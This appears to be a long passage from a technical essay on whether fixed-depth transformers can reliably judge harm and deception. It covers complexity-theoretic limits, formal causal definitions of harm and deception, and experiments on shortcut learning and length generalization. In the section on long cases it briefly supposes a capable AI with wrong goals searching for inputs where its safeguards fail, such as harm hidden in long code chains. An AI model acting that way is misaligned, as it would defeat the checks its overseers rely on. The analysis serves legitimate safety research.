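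Their experiments support this. With the depth fixed at 6 layers, they varied the width from 128 to 1,024, and each doubling let the network follow only about seven more shuffles. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width in the hundreds of trillions to match the 24-layer one. That is a very long extrapolation from four widths, but adding layers clearly takes fewer resources than adding width.

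*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) shows that a fixed number of layers can decide connection with a width that grows only slightly faster than the number of points, provided the feedforward part can compute any function of a token's vector. The network gathers a compressed description of all the links into a single token, and the feedforward part solves the problem from that token alone. Under this assumption, the feedforward part can contain as much depth as the problem needs without adding to the number of layers. In a real transformer the feedforward part has a small fixed depth, so the limit on width still applies.

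Width does matter for problems that require moving a lot of information at once. For example, finding two points that link to each other involves no chain of steps, but Yehudai and colleagues proved that with n points, and each token holding the links of one point, the product of width, precision, attention units and layers must grow at least in proportion to n. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that a single layer cannot look up an item in one table of n entries and then look up the result in another if H(d + 1)p < n log n, where H is the number of attention units, d the length of each token's vector, and p the number of bits per value. With 32 units and vectors of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, this bound applies to tables of more than about 124,000 entries. Long prompts can hold tables of that size, but no current language model has only one layer.

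### What the layer counts leave out

Merrill and Sabharwal's formulas show that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. In their experiments, the networks trained on a single task and received the correct running result after every shuffle, and ordinary text provides no such training. Training can also succeed on small cases of path-finding. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2025), a trained six-layer transformer found paths through a binary tree 15 levels deep, a task for which four doublings are enough.

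The formulas also assume that every layer is available for a single task. A language model has to use the same layers to work out what the words refer to, recall facts and choose its next word. *Turbo Connection* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Biran and colleagues that language models handle the first step of a two-step question in their lower layers and the second in their higher layers. For example, to name the capital of the country where someone was born, a model first identifies the country and then recalls its capital. Each layer has its own weights, so if only the lower layers can recall the capital, the model may identify the country too late to use it.

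Real models fall well short of what the formulas allow. Kurtulush tested the 28-layer Qwen model on school word problems that take between two and eight steps. It solved 91 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning, but only 23 per cent when it had to answer almost immediately. Across the tests, accuracy without written reasoning fell as the number of steps rose. Kurtulush attributes this to a bottleneck in depth. The depth limit in the theorems can't be the cause, because 28 layers are enough to give each of eight successive steps three layers. More likely, the model uses many layers for each step or never learned to do such sums in one pass.

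Some problems also need a much larger table than checking whether two points are connected. Take a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E", and ask what follows from some starting facts. Joining two paths gives another path with one start and one end, so a table with n² entries can hold every result. Joining these two rules gives "if A and B and D, then E", which has three conditions. Further joins can add more, and n statements have 2^n possible sets of conditions, far too many for a table. The network could instead apply every rule once per round, but this takes as many rounds as there are steps in the longest chain of deductions. Even if each round took only one layer, Kimi K3's 93 layers could follow a chain of at most 93 steps.

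Complexity theorists expect that no method avoids this. NC is the class of problems that circuits of reasonable size can solve in a depth bounded by a power of log n. If NC is smaller than P, no transformer whose depth grows that slowly can work through all such sets of rules. Merrill and Sabharwal list solving systems of linear equations and evaluating arbitrary circuits as equally hard. Premise 4 therefore depends heavily on whether checking for harm is more like following paths or more like applying rules with several conditions.

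### Rare failures and common ones

Even where a fixed network must fail, the failures may be anything from extremely rare to almost universal. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measure this with what they call a task's ceiling. They fix a depth d and a size n^s, draw inputs of length n from some distribution, and ask what share of them the best circuit within those limits gets right. The depth and size have to come first, because otherwise a lookup table would always score 100 per cent. They then define three degrees of seriality:

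- A task is inherently serial if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right.
- It is average-case serial if, on long enough inputs, every shallow circuit fails on at least some fixed share of them.
- It is maximally serial if, on long enough inputs, no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing.

"Shallow" here means within TC0, and the input length that counts as "long enough" may depend on the circuit's depth and size. Every definition except the first depends on how often each input occurs.

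Shuffles of five objects provide an example of each, provided that TC0 is smaller than NC1. In the first example, nearly all lists contain at most three shuffles that move anything, and their other entries do nothing. A shallow circuit can pick out these shuffles by counting and look up their combined effect. If at most one list in 2^n is an exception, where n is the list's length, then at length 100 the circuit fails on fewer than one list in 10^30. The task is still inherently serial, because the circuit fails on some lists.

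Suppose every shuffle is a random choice from all 120 rearrangements. A shallow circuit can count whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible answers, and then guess among the other 60, so it is right one time in 60 instead of one in 120. No shallow circuit does much better, so the task is average-case serial, but it is not maximally serial because counting beats a blind guess. If the shuffles are random choices from the 60 in A5, which are all even, counting rules out none of the possible answers. A blind guess is right one time in 60 and no shallow circuit does noticeably better, so the task is maximally serial.

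Random lists from A5 are this hard because anyone can disguise a particular list as a random one. To disguise the list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, one chooses random shuffles h₀, h₁, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ with the single shuffle that undoes hᵢ₋₁, applies gᵢ, and then applies hᵢ. The new list is completely random. Each hᵢ between two neighbours is applied and then immediately undone, so the whole list undoes h₀, applies the original list, and then applies hₙ. The original result is easy to recover from this. If a shallow circuit did noticeably better than guessing on random lists, one could run it on many disguises of the same list and compare the answers statistically. This would solve every list and so put the problem in TC0.

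This trick has no obvious counterpart for harm and deception, since it is hard to see how anyone could turn a contrived case of deception, for example, into a typical one with the same answer. Hard cases of harm and deception could therefore be rare, even if recognizing them under a formal definition is as difficult as following shuffles.

Ordinary use would reveal the network's failures on a maximally serial task at once, because it would be close to guessing on all long inputs. Failures on an average-case serial task would also show up, because the network would get a fixed share of long inputs wrong. If a task is only inherently serial, the network can pass every ordinary test. For example, if it fails on one input in a million, a test with 10,000 random inputs has about a 1 per cent chance of including a failure. An adversary doesn't have to draw inputs at random, so its advantage over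 a tester is greatest on tasks of this kind.

An adversary in effect changes the distribution of inputs, which can raise the degree of seriality. In the example of lists whose shuffles are mostly idle, the adversary only has to submit a list in which every shuffle moves something. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for a path-following task. For transformers of any fixed depth, there is a distribution of inputs on which answers given in a single step stay a fixed amount below a perfect score.

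The adversary still has to find inputs on which the network fails, and they have to fit into the prompt. This is easy for shuffles when the network has few layers. In a test by He and colleagues, four-layer transformers that did not write out their steps lost track after about 30 shuffles. For connection among 99 points, a 32-layer network with the right weights makes no errors, so an attack at that size can succeed only if training did not produce those weights or the network uses some of its layers for other work.

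## How hard harm and deception are to compute under formal definitions

Premise 2 is that harm and deception are not shallow. To test it, we need definitions precise enough for a computer to apply. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed several, mostly with medicine, law or self-driving cars in mind, and nearly all are based on causal models.

A causal model is a list of variables, each with an equation that gives its value in terms of other variables. No variable depends on itself, even indirectly, so anyone who knows the background facts can work out every value in turn. To find out what would have happened if someone had acted differently, one changes the value of the act and works through the other equations again.

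### Harm as a comparison

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare how a person fared with how they would have fared under a default action, such as giving no treatment. The harm done by action a is

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}.

Here x is the circumstances, y is what actually happened, ā is the default action, and U measures how good a result is for the person. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have led to, with each outcome weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the default would have been better.

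Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 80 per cent survive. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The survival rates are the same, but the first treatment has an expected harm of 0 and the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people the second treatment kills would have lived without it.

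In a model without chance, computing h means working through the equations twice and comparing the results. With chance, this takes much more work, since 100 coin flips have 2^100 possible results. But 10,000 random samples can estimate a probability to within about one percentage point, and a network could process them in parallel. The network therefore needs its depth for working through the equations, while averaging adds width and hardly any depth.

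The depth required depends on the equations. If every variable is true or false and the equations use AND, OR and NOT, the model is a circuit. Suppose an injury occurs exactly when someone performs an act and the circuit outputs "true". Then the act is harmful exactly when the circuit outputs "true", so a procedure that always identifies harm correctly can evaluate any circuit. Circuit evaluation is P-complete, so if TC0 is smaller than P, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can compute this kind of harm in every model.

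### Turning a map into an injury

Harm is still hard to judge when the equations are as simple as "A brings about B". To see why, take any network of n points with one-way links, and suppose we want to know whether a path leads from point s to point t. We can rewrite this as a question about harm:

1. Turn each point into an event, and each link from A to B into the statement "A brings about B".
2. Let s be an action that someone performs, and let t be an injury.
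3. Stipulate that no other event happens unless an earlier one brings it about.
4. Let the default be not performing the action. Give the person a utility of 1 without the injury and 0 with it.

Causal models don't allow cycles, and the network may contain some, so we make n copies of each event, one for each moment from 0 to n − 1. Each statement "A brings about B" becomes "A at moment i brings about B at moment i + 1". Once an event has happened, it counts as having happened at every later moment. A path between two events needs at most n − 1 links, so n copies are enough.

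If a path leads from s to t, the action sets off every event along it and the injury follows. Without the action nothing happens, so h = 1. If there is no path, the person is unhurt either way and h = 0. Anything that judges every such list of statements correctly can therefore decide, for every network, whether a path leads from s to t. A very shallow circuit can do the rewriting because each link is handled separately. If TC0 is smaller than NL, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can judge harm correctly in every case. The same conclusion holds for hard-attention transformers without relying on a conjecture.

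In a small example, opening the valve floods the cellar, a flooded cellar shorts out the pump, the cooling stops without the pump, an overheated boiler bursts, and a burst boiler scalds the operator. On these statements alone, opening the valve harms nobody, because nothing links the loss of cooling to the boiler. If we add "without cooling, the boiler overheats", opening the valve scalds the operator. The added sentence mentions neither the valve nor the operator, so the judge has to follow the whole chain.

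So premise 2 is true of harm under this definition, if the usual conjectures hold. This matters little for simple chains of realistic size, since 32 layers are enough for 99 events. But many harms have joint causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, neither company's waste would have killed them alone. A chain of such events consists of rules with several conditions. Theorists know of no doubling method for such rules, so the depth needed to judge such a harm may grow in proportion to the length of the chain.

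### Harm as a cause

Judging harm by comparing outcomes with and without an event gives the wrong answer when a second threat would have led to the same outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) discusses a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so this comparison implies that the heart attack didn't harm him.

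Halpern's definition of causation avoids this by letting us hold some facts at their actual values while we change others. The cannonball did not in fact kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Beckers and colleagues build on this definition. An action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

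- The outcome has a utility below some default level d.
- The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The causal condition holds if, for some set W of variables, switching to the alternative produces the better outcome when the variables in W keep their actual values. If the action has several parts, every part must also be necessary. When W is empty, this is the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have happened without the action. The valve passes that test whenever the chain is complete, so the reduction from connection also works for this account with d = 1.

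The difficulty is finding W, because n variables have 2^n subsets. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event caused another is NP-complete. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly when given the right hint, which here is W. To picture the proof, suppose a master switch is off, n other switches copy it, and a lamp lights only if the master is on and some logical formula about the other switches is true. To test whether the master being off is a cause of the lamp being off, we turn the master on. The other switches follow, except those we hold at "off". Choosing which switches to hold therefore sets the truth values in the formula, and the master being off is a cause exactly when some choice makes the formula true. Deciding whether such a choice exists is the standard NP-complete problem.

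If the cause may have several parts, the problem is complete for a slightly larger class, D^P, because one must also rule out smaller causes. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) showed that the problem is harder still under earlier versions of the definition.

These results have little to do with depth, so they support premise 2 less than they seem to. Ordinary programs face the same search, and no known method avoids it in the worst case. A circuit could test every set W at once and combine the answers with a single OR gate, so the search makes the circuit wider rather than deeper. With 20 variables, it would have to test about a million sets.

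Beckers and colleagues consider the hardness "unlikely to be a problem in practice", because they expect the relevant models to have few variables. But *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) reports that the search is hard even in relatively small models. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) uses SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true and are often fast even though their worst case is slow. A fixed-depth network and a program differ in their ability to do a more basic task, following an action's consequences. A program can do this in one sweep through the equations.

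### Deception as an intended false belief

Ward, Everitt and colleagues define deception using structural causal games, which are causal models where some variables are decisions and each agent has a utility. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
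- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention depend only on behaviour. T believes φ if T acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that φ is false. S intends an outcome if S would have been willing to choose an alternative had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

In their example, S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. S can defend or retreat. T sees this choice but not S's strength, and wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is retreating if it is weak. When S is weak, its behaviour meets all the conditions for deception. It defends and gets 2 points, because if it retreated, T would attack and it would get only 1. If T were certain not to attack, S would retreat and get 3, so S defends in order to prevent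 the attack, which makes that outcome intentional. T falsely believes that S is strong, because it acts as though S were strong and would attack if it saw that S was weak. S doesn't count as believing that it is strong, because it would defend either way.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks for deception by going through every possible setting of a game, and they warn that this might become intractable for larger games. Here too, a network could check the settings in parallel, so the remaining question is how much depth it needs to check one setting.

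That depth can be large because φ may be any statement about the world. Suppose a seller tells every buyer that waste from a nearby mine cannot reach the well. The seller wants the sale and would be honest if the sale were certain. The buyers believe the claim and would walk away if they knew it was false. Under the definition, the seller deceives a buyer exactly when the claim is false, meaning that some chain of streams and ditches leads from the mine to the well. A perfect judge of deception can therefore also determine whether the mine and the well are connected. The depth in this case comes entirely from the landscape, since everyone's beliefs and motives are simple.

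### Beliefs about beliefs

Deception can also involve beliefs about other people's beliefs. Logicians usually model belief with possible situations. Alice is certain of something if it is true in every situation she considers possible. She is certain that Bob is certain of it if, for each of those situations, it is true in every situation Bob would consider possible there. Each further level of belief adds one more step from situation to situation.

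This makes nested belief another form of connection. Suppose villages A, B, C, D and E stand in a row, with a road between each pair of neighbours, and a treasure is hidden at one end of a road. Alice knows only which village it is in, Bob knows only which road it is on, and each knows what kind of information the other has. The treasure is in A, on the road to B, so Bob thinks it could be in A or B. If it were in B, Alice would think it might be on the road from B to C, and if it were on that road, Bob would think it might be in C. So although both are certain that the treasure is not in C, Alice is not certain that Bob is certain that Alice is certain that Bob is certain of this.

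On any map, each extra round of "Alice is certain that Bob is certain" reaches one road further. Suppose Carol, who hid the treasure, wants Alice to think that Bob thinks that Alice thinks, and so on for k rounds, that it is not in village t. She succeeds exactly when t is more than k roads from where she hid it. With n villages and n − 1 rounds, judging whether she has succeeded means deciding whether any path leads from the hiding place to t, which is the problem of connection through two-way links.

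Joining steps in pairs works here too, so a thousand rounds need only about ten doublings. Doubling no longer helps if the levels alternate between "is certain that" and "thinks it possible that". The first acts like an AND gate because the claim must hold in every situation the person considers possible, and the second acts like an OR gate because one such situation is enough. If people may consider any situations possible, such statements can encode any circuit, and evaluating them is as hard as working through a chain of joint causes.

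A program can still evaluate these statements fairly quickly, given the full list of situations, but that list can become very long when beliefs change over time. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) studied the problem of working out who believes what after an observed series of actions. Each action may multiply the number of situations by the number of ways it could have happened, so twenty actions with two possibilities each can multiply it by about a million. They proved that the problem is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory bounded by a fixed power of n.

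PSPACE is strictly larger than L, which contains uniform TC0. So no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can track changing beliefs correctly in every case, and this conclusion doesn't depend on a conjecture. As with the permanent, though, we learn little about depth from this result, because the problem is probably too hard for ordinary programs as well.

Van de Pol and colleagues found that the problem of reasoning about other people's beliefs is already NP-hard with a single level of belief, although cognitive scientists often assume that the difficulty comes from nesting ("I think that you think that I think"). The problem becomes manageable if both the number of actions and the number of possibilities per action are small.

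Logicians have also studied the problem of deciding whether any situation could make a given statement about beliefs true. With more than one agent, this problem is PSPACE-complete, according to *Complexity through Translations for Modal Logic with Recursion* (2022), although *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (2023) notes that limiting how deeply beliefs about beliefs are nested often makes it much easier. A judge of deception doesn't need to solve this problem, because the judge has an actual situation to examine.

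### Undecidability and the difficulty of verification

A broader argument uses a 1953 theorem by Henry Rice. Suppose a checker could correctly determine whether any given program would ever do something harmful. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when P eventually stops, so the checker could be used to determine whether P stops. No algorithm can do that for every program, so the checker can't exist. Rice's theorem extends this argument to every property of a program's behaviour, except those that all programs have or no program has.

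*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI systems that can run any program, and also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some safe systems cannot be proved safe.

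Neither argument supports premise 2. The checker in Rice's theorem can be any program, with unlimited time and memory, so replacing a circuit with a program doesn't avoid the theorem's limit. The tasks also differ, because Rice's theorem is about predicting everything a system might ever do and premise 2 is about judging one case from its description.

If anything, fixed depth is an advantage here. Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems that are guaranteed to stop, and a single forward pass always does. An inspector could also, in principle, test every input up to any given length.

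*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility" for safe AI. They concern how hard it is to find, verify, train or store a safe system, and none of them depends on the number of layers. The verification pillar uses a network that behaves safely on an input of m bits exactly when those bits satisfy a given logical formula. The network is perfectly safe only if every input satisfies the formula, and checking this is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as showing that an NP problem has no solution.

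The proof covers only error rates below 2^−m. Yao argues that society will demand error rates of one in a billion, and that for complex systems this falls within the intractable range. But one in a billion is that low only if m is at most 29, and a tester can then try every input, since there are at most 537 million. For longer inputs, the theorem does not settle whether a rate of one in a billion is hard to verify. About 4.6 billion random tests without a failure would establish with 99 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a billion, though only for inputs like those tested.

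Yao's claims that safe systems are rare are also weak. One rests on counting all the functions a network could compute and assuming that exactly one is safe. By the same count, correct addition is just as rare, yet networks can learn to add numbers of a fixed length. Another claim is that safe settings of the weights have zero volume, so a random search would never find one. The proof shows that a small change to the weights can reduce a network's safety margin, but this makes the network unsafe only if it had no margin to spare. In Yao's own test, 0.372 per cent of 50,000 randomly chosen policies were safe.

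### Vague concepts and human judges

The formal definitions might be more exact than the concepts they stand for. Beckers and colleagues quote the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace the concept. Under their own definition, whether an act is harmful can depend on the choice of default utility. A diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter if the default is receiving one, as it arguably is in the United States, but not where nobody expects tips. If there is no fact about which default is right, a network can't be wrong about such a case, so it makes little sense to call its judgement an approximation.

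This objection applies to borderline cases, but the reduction doesn't use any. Scalding is clearly bad for the operator, and going unhurt is a reasonable default. The only open question is whether the chain from the valve to the boiler is complete. Any precise definition of harm that agrees with common sense about scalding is therefore at least as hard to compute as connection.

Treating harm as a matter of degree doesn't remove the difficulty either, because a judge who assigns degrees must still determine whether the event contributed at all. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make an event decisive. In a vote of 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a degree of 1, and in a vote of 11 to 0, each has a degree of 1/6.

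Vagueness is a more serious problem for deception by AI systems, because researchers disagree about what counts as deception. *AI Deception* (2025) does not require intention, only that a signal systematically creates false beliefs that benefit the sender. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) objects that broad behavioural definitions may be useful for classifying risks but can't explain why a model misled someone. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39 per cent of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

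Ward's definition also depends on what an agent would have done if it had observed something else. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that this is hard to test in a language model, because changing the prompt may change the model's beliefs or may just lead it to play a role. There may be no definite answer to whether some of a language model's outputs are deceptive. There is a definite answer for the seller at the well, since the only thing in doubt is where the water flows.

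Human judgement is limited too. Van de Pol and colleagues adopt the thesis that people can only compute what is feasible in a realistic amount of time, and *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* cites the view that people reason about only a limited number of levels of belief. If "harmful" just means "harmful in the judgement of a careful person", then the concept is no deeper than the reasoning such a person can do, and a network with enough layers might match that depth.

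But people aren't limited to a fixed number of steps, as a forward pass is. Someone who can't follow a chain in their head can draw a diagram or return to it the next day, and accident investigators may spend months on a single crash. The fairer standard is what people would conclude after as much thought as the case requires, and premise 2 still holds by that standard.

### Who chooses the long cases

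Most actual harms involve short causal chains. A stabbing takes one step, and the examples that Beckers and colleagues analyse use models with only a handful of variables. Long chains are usually unreliable. If each link works nine times in ten, a chain of 50 links works about once in 200 attempts, so someone who wants to hurt people has little reason to plan one. A network that judged only short chains correctly would therefore do well on nearly all real cases.

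An adversary can change this. Yao argues that worst-case analysis is appropriate for advanced AI because a capable system with the wrong goals searches for the cases in which its safeguards fail. The argument has some force, but the adversary needs a harm that is both hard to follow and sure to work. Long, reliable causal chains are rare in ordinary life but common in software, where each step almost always leads to the next as intended, so premise 2 matters most for computer code. For example, a program can pass a value through thousands of operations, many of them with joint conditions, before using it to decide whether to delete a hospital's records.

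## Training experiments on inputs longer than those seen in training

A network that learns about harm from ordinary examples will be trained mostly on short causal chains. How it judges long chains depends on what it learned from the short ones. It may have learned the rule that defines the concept, or a shortcut, meaning a test that takes less computation and agrees with the rule on nearly all the training examples. Testing it on more examples of the same kind won't reveal which it learned, because the rule and the shortcut almost always give the same answers on them.

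Researchers train a small network on short inputs and test it on longer ones. They use artificial tasks, such as parity, because a program can produce millions of examples and compute the right answer at any length. If the network stays correct on inputs longer than any in its training data, it has achieved length generalization.

Li and Cotterell trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. On parity, the best of 15 transformers was right 52.1 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. An LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory, made no mistakes in any of its 15 runs, so the short strings were enough to learn the rule from. But these transformers had no information about position, which Chiang and Cholak's construction for parity relies on, so they may have been unable to express parity. Huang,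 Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, also tested transformers that had position information, and these still failed on parity for longer strings.

Huang and colleagues cite several earlier groups that found parity hard for transformers. One of these groups, Delétang and others, compared network designs using the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks patterns by the kind of memory needed to recognise them. Liu and others proved that transformers with few layers can imitate many finite automata, using parallel methods that take fewer steps than reading the string in order. Trained transformers, however, generalised to longer strings for some automata and not for others, and for some time no theory explained the difference.

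### How a shortcut for "connected to" wins

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training may settle on a shortcut for the concept "connected to". It starts with a simplified transformer whose capacity can be calculated exactly. Each point in the graph has a vector that initially lists the point and its neighbours. In each layer, the network compares every pair of lists. With the right weights, each point adds to its list the entries of any list that overlaps with it.

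Each layer triples the reach of the lists. If every list covers points up to r links away, two points whose lists overlap are at most 2r links apart, and adding one point's list to the other's extends its reach by up to r more. The lists start with a reach of one link, so they reach 3 links after one layer, 9 after two, and 3^L after L layers. This is faster than Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, which needs two layers for each doubling, because here each point's vector is wide enough to list every other point.

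Ye and colleagues also proved that no choice of non-negative weights does better. The limit depends on a graph's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected points. An L-layer network can handle every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, but it gets some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1 wrong. Trained networks came close to this limit even when their weights could be negative. Two-layer networks were at least 99 per cent accurate on points up to 9 links apart, and three-layer networks on points up to 27 links apart, but neither was reliable beyond those distances. An ordinary two-layer transformer also stopped being reliable after 9 links.

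They then trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on a billion random graphs of 20 points, where each pair of points had an 8 per cent chance of a link. On new graphs of the same kind, the network almost always judged correctly, for every pair, whether a path connected the two points. They also tested it on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, and on graphs made of two separate groups of ten points, with every point linked to all the others in its group. On both, the share of graphs with no mistakes fell to nearly zero. This measure is strict, since one error among 190 pairs counts as a failure, but the result is still surprising because two layers can handle the longest path in a chain, which has 9 links, and points in the same group are only one link apart. Adding layers and changing the training settings did not help.

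The network had learned to rely on how many links each point has. In a random graph, two points with many links are usually connected, because they tend to belong to the same large cluster. Link counts are misleading for the two tightly linked groups, where every point has nine links but no link joins the two groups.

Six points are enough to make this shortcut fail. Suppose A, B and C are all linked to one another, and so are D, E and F, forming two separate triangles. Now suppose instead that the six points form one ring, from A through B, C, D, E and F back to A. Every point has two links in both graphs, so a rule based only on the number of links must give the same answer in both about whether A and D are connected, even though they are connected only in the ring.

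A single layer that compares lists gets both graphs right. In the ring, A's list (F, A, B) overlaps with C's list (B, C, D), so the layer adds C's list, which includes D, to A's. In the triangles, A's list does not overlap with any list from the other triangle.

### Why the training graphs decide the outcome

Ye and colleagues showed that if the network treats all points alike, its weights split into two parts. One carries out the rule by combining lists, and the other computes the shortcut from the number of links at each point. Trained networks came close to this form without being forced into it. Training can make either part dominant, depending on the graphs.

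When two connected points in a graph are too far apart for the network's depth, the rule can't find the path between them. Only the shortcut can raise the score for that pair, so training strengthens the shortcut. Training on graphs made of separate pieces weakens it, because it wrongly connects points in different pieces. In a run with one layer, the rule and the shortcut both grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, and then the shortcut began to shrink.

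The proof that deep graphs strengthen the shortcut covers only connected graphs. These are rare in the 20-point experiment, where the average graph has about four points with no links. The theorem therefore doesn't fully explain the experiment's results, even though they fit it.

The theory suggests removing every training graph whose diameter is above the network's capacity. When Ye and colleagues did this with one-layer networks, the part that carries out the rule made up nearly all of the weights, measured by their squared size. With the ordinary two-layer transformer, they removed every graph with a diameter above 9. The network could then handle the two chains and also did better on the two tightly linked groups.

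The cut-off on the diameter of training graphs can be too low or too high. A one-layer network, which has a capacity of 3, learned to follow paths of 2 links but not 3 when the training graphs had diameters of at most 2. When they had diameters of up to 4, the network used the shortcut again. A small share of graphs above the capacity did no harm, and the network still made no mistakes on separate chains as long as the rule accounted for more than about 90 per cent of the weights.

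Filtering doesn't remove the depth limit, so a two-layer network that has learned the rule will still classify points ten links apart as not connected. But its errors are predictable, whereas the shortcut can fail on graphs with six points.

The experiment also suggests that limited depth can cause errors indirectly. Examples too deep for the network teach it a shortcut, which then gives wrong answers in shallow cases it could have handled. If the same happens with harm, training on descriptions whose causal chains are too long for the network might teach it to rely on surface features, such as whether a text mentions a weapon. These descriptions would be harder to filter out than deep graphs, because a short program can compute a graph's diameter, but nobody has a program that measures the length of the causal chain in a written description.

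### Searching larger graphs

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues, 2024) found the same dependence on training data in a related task. The network receives a list of one-way links, a starting point and a goal, and has to output the next point on a path to the goal. The difficulty depends on how many steps the network has to look ahead to tell the right branch from a dead end.

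Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on graphs with up to 41 points. In ordinary random graphs, looking one or two steps ahead is usually enough, and examples that need more become exponentially rarer. A network trained on such graphs did poorly even on examples that needed five steps, although some of its training examples needed that many. The researchers then built a balanced training set in which every number of steps from 1 to 20 was equally common and simple shortcuts did not work. A network trained on it was almost always right.

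When the balanced training set stopped at 12 steps, the network could handle 13 and 14 but no more. The same design handled 20 steps after training on them, so the network had enough layers to look further. Saparov and colleagues traced which points passed information to which and found that the networks had learned a form of the doubling method, but did not always merge the longest paths available. Six layers of doubling are more than enough for 12 steps, so training did not require the networks to use each layer fully.

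Larger graphs made the task harder to learn. When networks had eight layers and vectors of only 16 numbers, the share of training runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues also trained networks of many sizes on graphs with up to 31 points, and larger networks did not need less training to find the full solution. They say that much larger models might behave differently. Letting a network write down its search made the task easier to learn, but it was still harder on larger graphs.

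The difficulty also grew with size when each link was a sentence, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus". These inputs have the same form as the statements about the valve and the boiler, so the experiment is a fairly close model of judging harm along a simple causal chain.

### Which rules carry over to longer inputs

According to Huang and colleagues, Zhou and others conjectured in 2024 that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a small programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer, with strict limits on the use of position numbers. The conjecture fitted their experiments, but RASP-L had no complete definition, so nobody could prove that a task could not be solved in it.

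Huang and colleagues replaced RASP-L with an extended form of C-RASP, a language that Yang and Chiang had defined precisely. A C-RASP program runs at every position in a text, and it can do four things:

- check which symbol is at that position;
- combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not";
- count how many positions so far meet a condition;
- add, subtract and compare counts.

The extended form can also look back a fixed number of places and check a position's remainder after division by a fixed number. Neither form has loops, and one program must work for every input length.

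Majority takes one line, which checks whether there are more 1s than 0s so far. Nested brackets of a single type take two conditions. The numbers of opening and closing brackets must be equal at the end, and the number of positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones must be zero. Parity has no program, even in the extended form, because its value switches more often than the result of any fixed list of comparisons between counts can.

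Whether C-RASP can express copying a text depends on whether tokens repeat. If every token is different, the network can look up the last token it wrote in the original text and write the one that follows it. In "the cat saw the dog", this method fails at "the", because either "cat" or "dog" could come next. The network would have to track its position in the text, which C-RASP can't do in general. Huang and colleagues proved this by bounding how much information can pass from the first half of a text to the second. In the networks that correspond to C-RASP, the limit is about log n bits, but an arbitrary text of n tokens contains on the order of n bits.

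They also proved that tasks with a C-RASP program generalise under an idealised form of training. For each length n, the training procedure selects a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2 and is nearly as simple as possible. Complexity here includes the number of layers, the size of the weights and the precision. If the task has a C-RASP program, the complexity of the selected transformers stays bounded as n grows, which leaves only finitely many methods to choose from. Every wrong method makes a mistake at some length and is ruled out once the training inputs are that long, so eventually only correct methods remain.

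The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be, and *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that no algorithm can compute this length for every C-RASP task. Real training also doesn't cover every short input or find the simplest solution. The theorem doesn't prove that tasks outside C-RASP fail at twice the training length, so the evidence for that is experimental.

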